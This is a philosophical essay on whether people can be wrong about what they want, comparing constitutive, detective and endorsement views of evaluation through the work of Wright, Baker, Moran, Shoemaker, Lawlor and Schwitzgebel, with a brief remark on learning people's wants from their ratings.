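# Can a mind be wrong about what it wants? Constitutive and detective views of evaluation

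## What it would be to misjudge one's own wants

When people choose, something in them rates one option, outcome or plan as better than another, and they tend to go for the better one. Many artificial agents choose in much the same way. The evaluator is whatever does the rating, in a person or a machine. Philosophers disagree about how its ratings relate to what the person or agent wants, where "want" covers any desire or preference. Some hold that the ratings are the wants, so a rating cannot get a want wrong. Others hold that wants exist independently and that ratings report them, accurately or not. On a third view, the wants that matter are those a person would stand by after thinking it over. The dispute belongs mostly to the study of self-knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) defines as knowledge of one's own mental states. It also matters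 for any attempt to teach a machine what people want by showing it their judgements.

Suppose an engineer who designs bridges gets the chance to run her department. She rates the promotion well above staying where she is. She applies and gets it, but six months later she is miserable. What went wrong?

She may have been wrong about what the job would involve. She pictured herself deciding which bridges to build, but the work turned out to be budgets and staff disputes. If she had known, she would have rated it lower.

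Or her wants changed. She wanted the job when she applied but no longer wanted it by the time she started. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, mentions a diner who orders a dish he wants and no longer wants it when it arrives. Someone can also order a dish he doesn't want and start wanting it when he sees it. In cases like these, the original rating was not mistaken.

A stranger possibility is that she misjudged her wants. The job is what she expected and she hasn't changed, but she never wanted it, though she thought she did. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Knowledge* describes such a case. Kate believes a friend's mistaken claim about what Kate wants. She actually wants to live in the city but hasn't reflected enough to notice.

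Finally, there may have been no settled fact about what she wanted. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* points out that a person can see something attractive in having a thing, in not having it, in both or in neither. If the engineer was drawn both ways, "she wanted it" and "she didn't" may each be too simple to be true. Her later remark, "I didn't want it", is also ambiguous, because she could mean that she had no desire for the job or that she desired not to have it. A second encyclopedia entry called *Self-Knowledge* describes someone who slowly warms up and passes through borderline cases of feeling cold. On some theories of vagueness, there is no fact in those cases about whether the person feels cold, so there is nothing the person fails to know.

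It can be hard to tell a want one hasn't discovered from one that doesn't exist. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and hears the words "have another" in her head. Katherine may feel that she really does or doesn't want a second child and has yet to find out which. She may also come to suspect that she is just ambivalent. Lawlor takes the experience of searching seriously, and thinks it inaccurate to insist that Katherine has no desire until she knows of one. This is a fair description of how the search feels, but weaker evidence that there is a desire to find, since people also search hard for things that aren't there.

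Nobody disputes that people mispredict, change and waver. The quarrel is over whether someone can misjudge a want at all.

The engineer's misery doesn't settle whether she wanted the job. Marcus thinks such misery can be evidence of what someone wanted, and imagines a person who longs for an affair with a film star, has it, and hates it. That person could say "I thought I wanted it but I didn't", or "I wanted it, and it was a mistake". Marcus argues that the first remark uses "want" in its central sense, because a person who asks herself what she wants is asking a real question, and her answer can't be guaranteed to be right whatever she chooses. But he is writing only about desires that aim at enjoyment, not those that come from a judgement about what ought to be done, such as a parent's wish to split the bacon evenly between the children. If the engineer took the job because she thought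 the department would fall apart without her, she may have wanted it all along and still be miserable.

### Forecast and score

To rate a plan, a person forecasts its outcome and scores that outcome. If *f(p)* is the outcome she forecasts for a plan *p*, and *s* is the function she uses to score outcomes, then her rating of the plan is *s(f(p))*. A plan can therefore get a bad rating because of *f*, *s*, or both.

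Every view allows errors in *f*, because what a department head does all day doesn't depend on how anyone rates the job. Even someone who thinks that ratings simply are wants can say that the engineer wanted the job she imagined and got a different one. The views disagree about whether *s*, her score for the outcome, can still be wrong about how much she wants it when she has a full and accurate description of it.

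Feelings make it hard to tell a bad forecast from a bad score. Marcus observes that people often imagine a situation accurately but misimagine their own response to it. The engineer, for example, might have known all about the budgets and wrongly thought she would enjoy them. How she will feel in March is a fact about the future, like the length of the March meetings, so it seems to belong in the forecast. If so, we can explain many ordinary disappointments without supposing that anyone misjudged a want. Marcus could resist this. On his account, the desire is itself a pleasure taken in imagining the thing, a "shadow" of the pleasure of having it, so the score isn't a separate step that begins after a dispassionate prediction of feelings is complete.

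The split is still useful because it isolates the hard case. In that case, the engineer has a perfect forecast of the promotion, including the dull afternoons and her own misery, and still rates it above her old job. If she can be wrong about what she wants even then, wanting must involve more than her current rating.

### Two things called evaluation

"Evaluation" can mean a conscious judgement, as when the engineer thinks, or tells a friend, "I want this promotion". Philosophers call that a self-ascription. The word can also mean an automatic process that ranks options and drives choice, whether or not she ever puts the ranking into words. This process makes her mind drift to the new office during meetings. The judgement and the ranking can differ. For example, she may tell everyone that she wants the job but keep putting off the application.

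So a view can be constitutive about one kind of rating and detective about the other. One natural combination treats the automatic rating as the want itself and the self-ascription as a report of it. The standard picture of desire, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests this combination. On that picture, wanting lemonade consists partly in being disposed to go to the refrigerator when one believes there is lemonade in it, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking some. One could easily have such a disposition without ascribing the want to oneself. Lawlor's account of Katherine fits the detective half. Katherine infers her desire as the best explanation of her daydreams, pangs of envy and inner speech, and her inference could be wrong. Lawlor leaves open whether the desire causes the daydreams or partly consists of them, and so takes no side on what makes something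 a want.

Coliva, in *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes two kinds of wants. Commissive wants rest on an actual or potential assessment of reasons, and a person is answerable for them. Other wants are bare dispositions. Coliva is a constitutivist about commissive wants: a rational person with the right concepts who has such a want will judge that she has it, and if she judges that she has it, she does. The judgement can even create the want. None of this holds for bare dispositions. Suppose the engineer weighs the reasons, concludes "I want to run the department", and then delays for weeks. On Coliva's account, she is right about her commitment, but she also has a disposition that runs against it, which she may have to discover as an onlooker would. This preserves her authority about her own mind, but it leaves two answers to the question of what she really wants, and if she hoped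 to act on her wants, she still has to choose between them.

The size of the want also matters. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne imagines an office worker, Jim, whose claim to want a cup of tea is almost beyond doubt because he drinks the tea and looks satisfied. If Jim said he wanted to be chief executive of the paper company, it would not be odd to wonder whether he did. The engineer's promotion is much more like the chief executive's job than the cup of tea, so an account of wanting based on thirst may not apply to her.

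### Which explains which

The three views differ over the direction of explanation. The model for that difference is Plato's *Euthyphro* (Project Gutenberg text), in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that all the gods love what is holy. Socrates asks whether they love it because it is holy or it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro accepts that they love it because it is holy. But a thing is dear to the gods only because they love it, not the other way round. Socrates concludes that being holy and being dear to the gods are different things, even if every holy act is dear to them. Euthyphro has named something true of holiness without saying what holiness is.

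The same question applies to wants. Suppose that the engineer's evaluator gives high ratings to just those things she wants.

- On the constitutive view, she wants the promotion because her evaluator rates it highly. The rating makes it the case that she wants it.
- On the detective view, her evaluator rates the promotion highly because she wants it, at least when the evaluator is working properly. The want is there whatever the rating, and the rating can misreport it.
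- On the endorsement view, she wants the promotion, in the sense that matters, because she would stand by it after reflection.

On the endorsement view, a person's own verdict settles what she wants, as on the constitutive view, but she may not have reached that verdict yet, so her present rating can be wrong, as on the detective view. The engineer with the perfect forecast rates the job highly and knows she will be miserable in it. A constitutive theorist would say that she wants the job and that the misery is one of its drawbacks. On the detective view, she might not want it at all. On the endorsement view, whether she wants it depends on whether her preference would survive careful thought.

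*Primary and Secondary Qualities*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a test that the philosopher Crispin Wright developed from Plato's question. Wright's main example is colour. In good light, an attentive person with normal sight judges that a thing is red if and only if it is red. Either such judgements determine which things are red, or they track a fact that holds independently of them. Wright counts only judgements made in good conditions, so someone who thinks that judgements determine colours can still say that a person in a dark room gets a colour wrong. A constitutive view of wants can likewise say that a person who is rushed or drunk gets their own wants wrong.

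Creating good conditions for judging something can change the thing being judged. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark. Someone has to turn on the light to judge its colour well, but in the light it turns green. Wright's repair is to say that if conditions are good, then the thing is red if and only if the observer judges it red. The same problem could arise for wants. A quiet week away might put the engineer in an ideal state to judge whether she wants the promotion, but it might also change what she wants. Wright's formula would then apply to her wants during that week and leave open what she wanted before it.

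Some positions fall between the constitutive and detective views. Baker, in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that a person's judgement about what she wants most sometimes partly determines what she wants most, and so makes itself true. On this view, other facts about her desires can also help determine what she wants most.

Even if the engineer's ratings always matched her wants, the match wouldn't show whether the ratings made the wants or perfectly detected them, because we would expect it either way. Wright makes this point with pain. A person who has the concept of pain judges that she is in pain exactly when she is. Her judgement is infallible, but it doesn't produce the pain. Wright therefore requires that nothing else explain the agreement before he says that judgements fix the facts.

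The label "constitutive" can mislead here. Lawlor groups three philosophers together because each makes self-knowledge depend on a constitutive relation between the want and the judgement about it. For Charles Taylor, interpreting oneself as having a desire helps to create the desire. For Richard Moran, a person knows her desire by making up her mind what to desire. Both explain the want by the judgement, whereas Sydney Shoemaker explains the judgement by the want. He holds that if a rational person with the right concepts has a desire, that is enough for her to know about it. The want and the judgement then match, but the judgement does not help to create the want, so Shoemaker's account is not constitutive in the sense of the Euthyphro question.

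Apparent unreliability does not decide between the two views either. Showing that a rating is wrong requires a separate measure of the want, and a constitutive theorist will reply that this measures something else, such as pleasure or habit. Experiments on self-knowledge have to address this objection.

The choice between these views matters to anyone who has to learn what another person wants from that person's judgements, such as a friend giving advice or a company training an AI system on its users' ratings. If the constitutive view is right, the learner has to interpret the judgements correctly and allow for bad forecasts, but there is no further want to discover. On the detective view, the judgements are evidence, and someone with better evidence could know a person's wants better than she does. On the endorsement view, the learner has to work out what the person would say after further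 thought, which is harder than either of the other tasks. Choosing the wrong view could mean overriding people who knew what they wanted, or giving people what they never wanted.

In Marcus's example, Issa is hungry and can't tell what she wants. Her roommate Rudy says ice cream, because whenever she asks that question, she is glad if she eats ice cream and realizes she made a mistake if she eats anything else. A detective theorist can say that Rudy knows what Issa wants before she does. A constitutive theorist can say that Rudy has predicted well what will please her, but that she doesn't want ice cream until the thought of it appeals to her. Marcus grants that Rudy's testimony may give Issa knowledge of her desire, but adds that if she goes to the freezer only because of that testimony, she is acting on Rudy's advice and not on the desire.

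## The view that evaluation fixes what is wanted

At its strongest, the constitutive view implies that an evaluator can't be wrong about what someone wants, because there is nothing for it to be wrong about. The argument runs:

1. A want is whatever settles how a person ranks her options.
2. Her evaluator does the ranking.
3. No further fact could make the ranking false.
4. So it makes no sense to say that her evaluator has got her wants wrong.

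The argument is about scores, not forecasts. If the engineer's forecast is perfect and her evaluator still ranks the promotion first, she wants it more, and anyone who says she doesn't really want it is misusing the word "want".

### Testing the premises

Wants plausibly have to affect rankings. If a supposed desire for fame never affected how a person ranked anything, it would be hard to say why it was a desire. But wants show themselves in other ways too. In *Self-knowledge: the Wittgensteinian Legacy* (1998), Crispin Wright mentions a prisoner who rattles the bars of his cell. The rattling expresses his desire to get out, but he doesn't do it in order to get out.

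People's feelings also don't always match their choices. Baker's *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* describes someone who would be very happy to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it. Another cup of coffee would give her very little satisfaction, yet she goes out in the rain to get one. Baker has no clear intuition about which she wants more. If a want were just whatever drives her choices, she would clearly want the coffee more.

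The word "settles" is also ambiguous. A want might settle a ranking by causing it, as the temperature settles the reading on a thermometer. Something could then interfere and make the ranking wrong. Or the want might simply be the ranking, which would rule out error. But a detective theorist denies that the want is the ranking, and the argument gives her no reason to change her mind.

If "evaluator" means the automatic process, the claim that the evaluator does the ranking is true by definition, but a person's conscious judgements about her wants can still be wrong. Wright's example is Jane Austen's Emma, who has never had a romantic thought about Mr Knightley. When her friend Harriet confesses to loving him, Emma is dismayed, wonders why, and within minutes concludes that he must marry no one but herself. Emma seems to have had this preference before she judged that she did. Wright adds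 that Austen can stipulate that Emma is right, but that a real person who reasoned this way could be seriously mistaken.

The automatic process may not produce a single ranking, either. As Baker points out, an advertisement can make someone want a CD more in the shop than she will once she gets it home. A person can badly want to say something unkind and, a moment later, badly want not to. To say what these people want, a constitutive theorist has to choose one of the rankings or combine them, and whatever justifies that choice is a fact other than how the person ranks things at that moment.

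This makes it hard to maintain that no further fact could make a ranking false. On Wright's reading, Wittgenstein noticed that we test claims about what people expect or hope against what they later say and do. If an expectation were a single event in the mind, it would either have happened or not, and later behaviour wouldn't matter. Intentions are similar. Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, quotes Wright's example of a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. That intention would require him to act in endlessly many possible situations. If a man ranks learning Portuguese first every Sunday night but never studies it, we have some reason to doubt that he wants to learn it.

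A constitutive theorist could reply that a want is the evaluator's ranking over many occasions, so a single hasty ranking can conflict with the others. That is sensible, but it concedes that an evaluator can make mistakes. She could instead say that pleasure, later behaviour and the rest are facts about something other than wanting. But this reply works only if a want just is a ranking, which the argument was supposed to establish. So if "settles" means "is", the argument assumes its conclusion, and if it means "causes", the want is a further fact that could make the ranking false. The conclusion might still be true, but it needs other support.

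### Judgements made under good conditions

Wright himself defends something weaker. He starts from the way people talk about their own minds. If a woman says that she has a headache, it is out of place to ask how she can tell, and it would be absurd for her to say that she doesn't know whether she has one. If she is sincere and understands the words, she has a headache. Simple statements about wants are similar in that we don't usually ask for evidence and we expect people to know what they want. But sincerity and understanding don't guarantee that such a statement is true, because people deceive themselves and think wishfully. Wright therefore gives these statements only weak authority, meaning that we should accept them without further evidence unless rejecting them would make better sense of what the person does.

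The test that Wright took from the *Euthyphro* is meant to show when judgements fix the facts they are about. His detailed application of it is to intention, so applying it to wants is an extension. For a person S and an action φ, he proposes:

*If conditions C hold, then S intends to φ if and only if S judges that she intends to φ.*

The conditions are that S has the relevant concepts, is attending to the question of what she intends, and is not deceiving herself about it. Hossein Khani sets out four requirements that this formula must meet before Wright will say that her judgements make it true that she has the intention:

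- Anyone who has the concept of intention can know that the formula is true just by thinking about it.
- The conditions must not amount to "whatever it takes for S to be right", which would make the formula trivial.
- The conditions must not presuppose any fact about what S intends.
- The best explanation of why the formula meets the other requirements must be that S's judgements fix the facts.

The requirement that S is not deceiving herself causes the trouble, because Wright uses "self-deception" for any motivated state that might make people wrong or ignorant about their intentions. To say that S meets the requirement is then close to saying that she is right about her intentions. Wright therefore drops the requirement and presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are.

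*Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of course notes, explains that without the condition, the formula is false as a generalisation, since some people deceive themselves. But we can still accept it for any particular person, say Jones, until we learn something that counts against it. Wright thinks this default needs explaining, and he explains it by arguing that Jones's view of his own intentions helps determine what they are.

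On this account, a person can be wrong about a particular want if she is distracted, drugged or self-deceived, but not about her wants in general. Wright contrasts this with the way we might discover that someone's colour vision or memory is so bad that we should stop trusting what she says about colours or her past. He thinks we can't regard someone as sincere and as understanding her own words while also regarding her as chronically unreliable about what she hopes, believes, fears and intends. If we discounted everything she said on those subjects, we could no longer think of her as having such attitudes.

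Hossein Khani thinks Wright needn't have worried about self-deception, because wholesale self-deception is not a plausible concern and isolated cases are local failures that Wright's account was never designed to handle. This may save Wright's theory of what intentions are, but it helps less in deciding whether the engineer is wrong about the promotion, since her case would be one of those local failures.

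The course notes also report an objection from Mark Johnston to the idea that judgements fix the facts at all. "She thinks she intends to go because she does intend to go" seems a perfectly good explanation. But suppose that intending to go is equivalent to judging, under good conditions, that one intends to. Substituting one for the other gives "she thinks she intends to go because she is attentive and thinks she intends to go", which explains nothing. The objection assumes that claims we can know to be equivalent just by thinking should be interchangeable in explanations. As a general principle, that is false. A man is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man, but he isn't a bachelor because he is a bachelor. The principle is more plausible if restricted to causal explanations, but then Johnston has to assume that intentions cause the judgements about them, which a constitutive theorist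 may deny.

Paul Boghossian objects that a judgement already has a content, so if judgements fixed every fact about the contents of people's minds, they would have to fix their own contents too. This is a serious problem for a theory of all mental states, but a theory of wants alone can avoid it by allowing that something else fixes the contents of judgements.

Miller, in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention* (2008), argues that Wright's defence would make shape depend on judgement too, though Wright assumes that it doesn't. Holton, in *Intention detecting*, thinks that Wright has confused whether we detect our intentions with whether we detect the concept of intention, and that even if Wright's account is right, it shows only that we don't detect the concept. Fashion may illustrate the difference. What is fashionable depends on people's responses, but someone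 can still find out that green is fashionable this year. So the claim that judgements help to determine wants doesn't, without further argument, rule out our detecting those wants.

### Making up one's mind

On Richard Moran's account, someone who asks herself whether she fears unemployment normally answers by considering whether unemployment is to be feared. In the same way, a person who asks whether she wants something considers whether it is worth wanting. She avows the want by making up her mind, rather than by reporting what she found inside herself.

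According to Lawlor, Moran accepts that people can have wants they can't avow. A woman might accept her therapist's word that she wants revenge while seeing no reason to want it. She knows about the desire as she might know about someone else's, and Moran thinks she is estranged from it. So a person can fail to know a want in the ordinary way, or can fail to make up her mind. But on Moran's account, a person, at least if she is rational, can't carefully conclude that something is to be desired, avow the desire on that basis, and still not have it.

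Baker objects that people often judge things worth wanting without wanting them. He recognises the value of many careers he has no wish to pursue, and of music that isn't to his taste. People also know which of several things they want most without thinking it is the best. The objection is strong when the options are all respectable and the choice is a matter of taste. It is weaker for wants that rest on reasons, such as the engineer's desire to keep her department from falling apart. If she decided the department would be fine without her, we would expect the desire to disappear.

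Baker begins his own account by doubting that there is always a fact about how much someone wants a thing. How much she wants it depends on how strongly she is motivated to get it and how she feels about having or missing it. There is no obvious scale for adding motivation and feelings together, and feelings are hard to compare even with each other. We can tell that the pride of finishing a first marathon outweighs the mild pleasure of a mediocre sitcom, but when two different feelings are close in strength, Baker thinks there is often no fact about which is stronger. He expects this to be common in large decisions, such as whether to have children, where feelings and inclinations keep changing.

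Here a person's judgement about what she wants can work like a judge's ruling. Baker borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A law bans vehicles from a park without specifying whether a skateboard is a vehicle. A judge rules that it is. Police and lawyers then act on the ruling, which makes it true that the law bans skateboards, even if the judge meant only to report what the law already banned. Baker calls such a judgement "verdictive". If the engineer concludes that she wants the promotion most, she will plan for it, give up other things for it and push herself when she tires. Dispositions to do these things help make a want strong, so her conclusion helps make itself true.

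Baker's model allows a good deal of error, and he says outright that it doesn't make anyone infallible. Often the facts about what someone wants most are already settled, and then her judgement about them is an ordinary report that can be false. When they aren't settled, her judgement may fail to settle them because she isn't rational enough to act on it. It can also start out false and become true as it changes how she behaves.

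Baker's theory also fits Lawlor's point that searching for a want feels like discovery, since a judge who extends the law may feel that she is only reading it. But someone who accepts the theory and realises that her preference is unsettled has no good evidence that she wants one thing more than the other. Baker admits that to settle her preference by believing she has one, she would have to believe irrationally. He thinks people can do this, and that the situation is probably rare.

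In Baker's theory, a person's judgement affects how strongly she wants something by changing what she is disposed to do. If the judgement changed nothing else about her, her want would stay as strong as it was. In practice, then, his theory is detective about settled wants and constitutive about some unsettled ones.

### Choice in place of judgement

Economists have a version of the constitutive view in which choice has the role that Wright and Baker give to judgement. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, a person who chooses *A* when she could have had *B* reveals that she prefers *A*. Many economists use this only as a method for studying behaviour and take no position on what a preference is. If it is taken as a theory of what preferences are, a person's choices settle what she prefers, whatever she says or thinks.

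Samuelson's theory then places no limit on how often people can be wrong when they say what they want. The engineer could insist for years that she prefers her old job and be wrong every time, because she keeps choosing the new one. Her choices can't misrepresent her preferences, but they may fail to reveal any. The theory requires her choices to be consistent, so if she chooses *A* when *B* is available, she must not choose *B* on another occasion when *A* is available. If she does both, no single, stable preference fits both choices, though the theory doesn't count either one as misrepresenting what she wanted.

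People choose between options as they understand them. A man who drinks from a glass of water may want water, or he may want gin and think the glass contains it. Baker's definition of how strongly a desire motivates allows for this: a person is more motivated towards one thing than another if she is disposed to choose it *when she believes* that those are her alternatives. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell what she believed. In terms of forecast and score, the observer can learn at most which plan got the higher total rating *s(f(p))*, and many different pairs of forecasts and scores would give the same result. So choices fix wants only together with further facts about belief.

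### Could a rational person be blind to her own wants?

Sydney Shoemaker argues against the detective view. If people knew their own attitudes through an inner detector, that detector could break. A person of normal intelligence and rationality, with all the relevant concepts, could then lack any special access to her own mind. Shoemaker calls this condition self-blindness, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out his argument that it is impossible.

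Suppose we offer such a person tea. If she wants some and is rational, she will normally say yes to "Shall I give you some tea?" If she also understands what wanting is, she will see that she should say yes to "Do you want some tea?" Likewise, she will say she believes it is raining whenever she would say it is raining. She will also see that something is wrong with "It's raining, but I don't believe it", an example of Moore's paradox. She would therefore talk about her own attitudes just as other people do, and it is hard to see what she would be missing. Shoemaker concludes that when a rational person with the right concepts has a want, knowing about it is nothing more than having it.

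According to another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Shoemaker thinks nobody can falsely believe that she has a certain belief. He takes apparent cases to be cases of contradictory beliefs. If the same were true of wants, the engineer who says she wants the promotion but keeps avoiding it would both want it and want not to have it.

Kind (2003) replies in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox* that Shoemaker confuses introspection with self-knowledge. A self-blind person could use the same evidence about herself that other people use, which could explain her sensible answers. She would then know her own mind but still lack the introspection that the rest of us have.

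Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, finds an ambiguity in "rational". It could mean that a person satisfies every requirement of rationality, including a requirement to know about her attitudes when the question interests her. A rational person then has this knowledge by definition, but her rationality isn't part of what makes up the knowledge. The knowledge is part of what makes her rational, just as paying her taxes is part of what makes her law-abiding. "Rational" could instead mean only that she is disposed to satisfy the requirements. Then she may reliably come to know her attitudes, but she could still fail to. Neither meaning supports Shoemaker's conclusion that the knowledge consists of the attitude together with rationality.

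Cox thinks a better argument is that beliefs about one's own attitudes come and go with the attitudes themselves. If the attitude is part of the belief, the belief can't outlast the attitude. But a very reliable way of detecting one's attitudes would produce much the same pattern. To decide between these explanations, it would help to find someone who still believes, without inferring it from evidence, that she wants something she has stopped wanting.

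Even if self-blindness is impossible, people could still be fallible detectors of their wants. Someone who couldn't read any road signs wouldn't be a competent driver, but competent drivers do sometimes misread a sign. Likewise, being rational might require some ability to detect one's own wants without requiring that it always work. Parrott (2017) similarly argues in *Self-blindness and self-knowledge* that the best explanation of why self-blindness is impossible, if it is, still treats a person's attitudes and her beliefs about them as entirely distinct.

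Shoemaker's question about tea is also much easier than the questions people struggle with. If someone could offer Katherine a second child, she would find "Shall I give you one?" no easier to answer than "Do you want one?" Her two answers may always match, as Shoemaker says, but both could still be wrong.

### If whatever seems right is right

The main objection to the strong claim comes from Wittgenstein. He imagines a man who keeps a diary of a certain sensation and writes "S" on each day he has it. Nothing outside the man's impression determines whether he has used the sign correctly. So whatever seems right to him is right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* summarises the wider argument as showing that nobody could have a language that others couldn't in principle understand, because he couldn't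 give its signs a meaning even for himself.

Wright's general point is that a report represents something successfully only if things could differ from how they seem to the reporter. Suppose the engineer's evaluator ranks the promotion first and nothing could make this ranking wrong. Then it is no achievement for the ranking to be right, and someone who says that her evaluator always reports her wants perfectly has said nothing about how good it is at reporting.

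The weaker views don't have this problem, because each allows what a person judges she wants to differ from what she does want. Wright appeals to evidence of self-deception, and Baker to the dispositions that a verdict may fail to change. For a revealed preference theorist, what a person says about her preferences can conflict with what she chooses.

The best answer for a defender of the strong claim is to accept Wittgenstein's conclusion and say that wants are not the kind of thing one gets right. The evaluator's ranking doesn't report a want, so, like thirst, it is neither accurate nor inaccurate. On this reading, evaluator error is incoherent because accuracy doesn't apply to the ranking, not because evaluators are infallible.

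This is a good answer for the automatic process that ranks options. It is much less convincing for the thought "I want the promotion". Some readers of Wittgenstein have tried to extend it by treating such statements as expressions of a mental state, like a groan or a smile, that don't claim anything. A common objection is that these statements, unlike groans, have logical implications. "I am in pain" implies that someone is in pain. Wright doesn't think this is decisive, because "I promise to be on time" also fits into longer arguments, though the speaker is making a promise, not describing one. He has two objections that he takes more seriously. A secret agent under torture may show no sign of pain, but it would be absurd to suggest that he knows less about it than torturers reading it off their instruments. And someone can think "my headache has gone", which is true or false, without expressing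 anything to anyone.

The same is true of wants. The engineer may be mistaken when she thinks she wants the promotion, even if wanting it is just her automatic evaluator ranking it first. The strong claim therefore rules out error in the ranking but not in her beliefs about it. It also removes a familiar reason for deferring to people about their own wants, which is that they are good at knowing them. If her evaluator's rankings deserve respect, it must be for some other reason, such as that they are hers.

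Baker's example of the coffee drinker is some evidence that wanting involves more than the ranking. Her motivation favours the coffee and her feelings favour the clean office, and it isn't obvious that her motivation alone determines what she wants.

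## The view that evaluation detects a separate disposition

A detective theorist who thinks that wanting involves more than ranking has to say what else it involves. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) describes two dominant conceptions of desire, as a state that motivates and as a positive evaluation. The second is little help here, because the desire might turn out to be the evaluator's own rating. Most candidates are therefore dispositions, meaning facts about what a person would do or feel in various circumstances. Sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water, and the engineer may likewise be disposed to eagerly accept an offer that nobody has made.

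### What a rating could get wrong

The simplest candidate is a disposition to act. On a popular version, stated in *A Puzzle about Desire* (Peterson 2017), to desire that *P* is to be disposed to act in ways that bring about *P*. What a person does also depends on her beliefs and her other desires. Someone who wants a glass of Syrah may look for one only if she thinks she can find it and that it won't kill her. On this account, if the engineer would let the deadline pass with the form on her desk and nothing to stop her, her judgement that she wants the promotion is false. The account is therefore detective about what she thinks she wants. It is close to constitutive about the automatic process that ranks her options, which can hardly be wrong in the same way because it is what disposes her to act.

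The main rival view appeals to pleasure. In the crude version that Peterson gives, to desire that *P* is to be disposed to feel pleasure if it seems that *P*, or displeasure if it seems that not-*P*. On this view, the automatic process can also be wrong about what someone wants. It might lead the engineer to apply for a job even though the news that she had got it would give her no pleasure. Her misery six months later is weaker evidence of such an error, because what matters is how she was disposed to feel when she applied.

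On the pleasure theory, predicting one's own feelings can also belong to the score rather than to the forecast, where it seemed natural to put it. If a want is a disposition to feel pleasure, someone who mispredicts her pleasure may have misjudged her want, and someone who knew exactly how she was disposed to feel would know what she wanted.

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to have any attitude is primarily to have a certain profile of dispositions. Earlier dispositional theories put behaviour first, but he calls his view "liberal" because it counts feelings and thoughts just as much. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) applies the view to a father who wants his daughter to do well in school. The father encourages her and leaves her alone to do her homework. He feels good when she succeeds, worries when she slacks, and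 catches himself daydreaming about her future. He makes plans around her schooling and rejects the idea of her dropping out to work in fashion.

Nobody has to fit the profile perfectly. The father won't encourage homework while the house is on fire, and an extravert can dislike some parties. But Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know how closely someone fits the profile, there is nothing more to find out about whether he has the desire. So a person's rating is false if he rates something highly but lacks most of the dispositions that go with wanting it. A former neighbour of Schwitzgebel's, whom he calls Ethan, owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan's actions and reactions generally favoured the truck, he would be mistaken if he sincerely said that he wanted the education more.

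The automatic process could also be wrong, though probably not for long. A sudden craving unconnected to anything else a person is disposed to do or feel is only what Schwitzgebel calls a "wraith" of a desire. If the craving lasted and began to affect her plans and moods, she would have more of the dispositions that make up the desire, and the craving would be harder to call a mistake.

Timothy Schroeder's 2004 theory locates desire in the brain's system for learning from reward. When things go better than expected, this system produces a signal that strengthens the habits of thought and action that led there. A person desires *P* if her brain treats *P* as a reward, meaning that representing *P* as the case tends to contribute to that signal. Desires usually lead to action and pleasure too, but on this theory those are only effects of desire. So the engineer could apply for the promotion,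 look forward to it, and still be wrong that she wanted it for itself, because her brain didn't treat it as a reward. She and her friends would find this hard to discover, and Peterson complains that Schroeder doesn't explain how people know what they want if this is what desires are.

Schroeder and Schwitzgebel disagree most clearly about imaginary aliens that act, feel and plan just as people do but have nothing like our learning system. Schwitzgebel would say that the aliens have desires, because he thinks the machinery matters only insofar as it supports the dispositions. Schroeder's theory implies that they don't. Most people will probably agree with Schwitzgebel about the aliens, but Schroeder could still be right about which state usually produces the dispositions in human beings.

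The last candidate is a lack rather than a psychological state. In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, Hunter proposes that to want something is simply to lack something one needs, as a dry geranium wants water. On this view, the engineer could be as ignorant of her wants as of her vitamin levels. This makes error easy to explain, but it may not address the kind of wanting in question, and Hunter has some sympathy with the reply that lacking what one needs is only one of the things "want" can mean.

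### Ways of finding out

In *Expression and the Inner*, David Finkelstein uses "detectivism" for theories on which a person can say what is in her own mind because she has found out what is there through some process. Finkelstein isn't a detectivist himself, and Navarro, reviewing the Spanish edition, describes his analysis of self-knowledge as expressivist. Finkelstein's term concerns how people know their own minds, whereas the detective view in this dispute concerns what wants are. Someone could hold that wants are dispositions and still doubt that anyone has a special way of detecting her own.

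One possible process is inner observation. Byrne traces this idea to John Locke, who thought that we perceive the workings of our minds much as we perceive things outside us. In later versions, a scanner in the brain registers a mental state and produces the belief that one is in it. A faulty scanner would produce false beliefs about what one wants.

Byrne objects that we never seem to meet anyone whose scanner has failed. Such a person could still find out what she believed about the weather by thinking about the weather, but she would have to infer from her scratching that her shin itched. Shoemaker had argued that a rational person couldn't be like this, but Byrne claims only that nobody is. The objection assumes that we know our beliefs without using the scanner. If a single scanner detected every mental state, we would expect its failure to affect our knowledge of our beliefs as well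 as our itches.

Lawlor also denies that we have a desire-detector, but she thinks that people often discover their wants by inference. Their evidence is usually what goes through their minds rather than their behaviour, since people don't need to watch themselves reach for a glass to learn that they want a drink. In Lawlor's example, Katherine asks why she keeps thinking about having a second child. She may notice that the baby she imagines is always just like the son she already has, and conclude that she wants to have him all over again more than she wants another child.

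Katherine can also test a conclusion, for example by keeping the old baby clothes and seeing whether that feels right. If "I want another child" is correct, the images that fill her mind should begin to change. She should stop feeling envious when friends announce pregnancies and start to wonder how to have a second child instead of whether she wants one. Lawlor warns that none of this is conclusive. Some people find not knowing what they want so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they come up with.

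Another problem is that living with an answer may create the want, which is how Baker thinks verdicts about unsettled desires work. We would therefore expect Katherine's mind to grow calmer whether she had found a want or made one, and waiting longer wouldn't show which she had done. The moment when she notices which baby she has been imagining is better evidence for detection, because she didn't choose that detail and it counts against the answer she was about to give.

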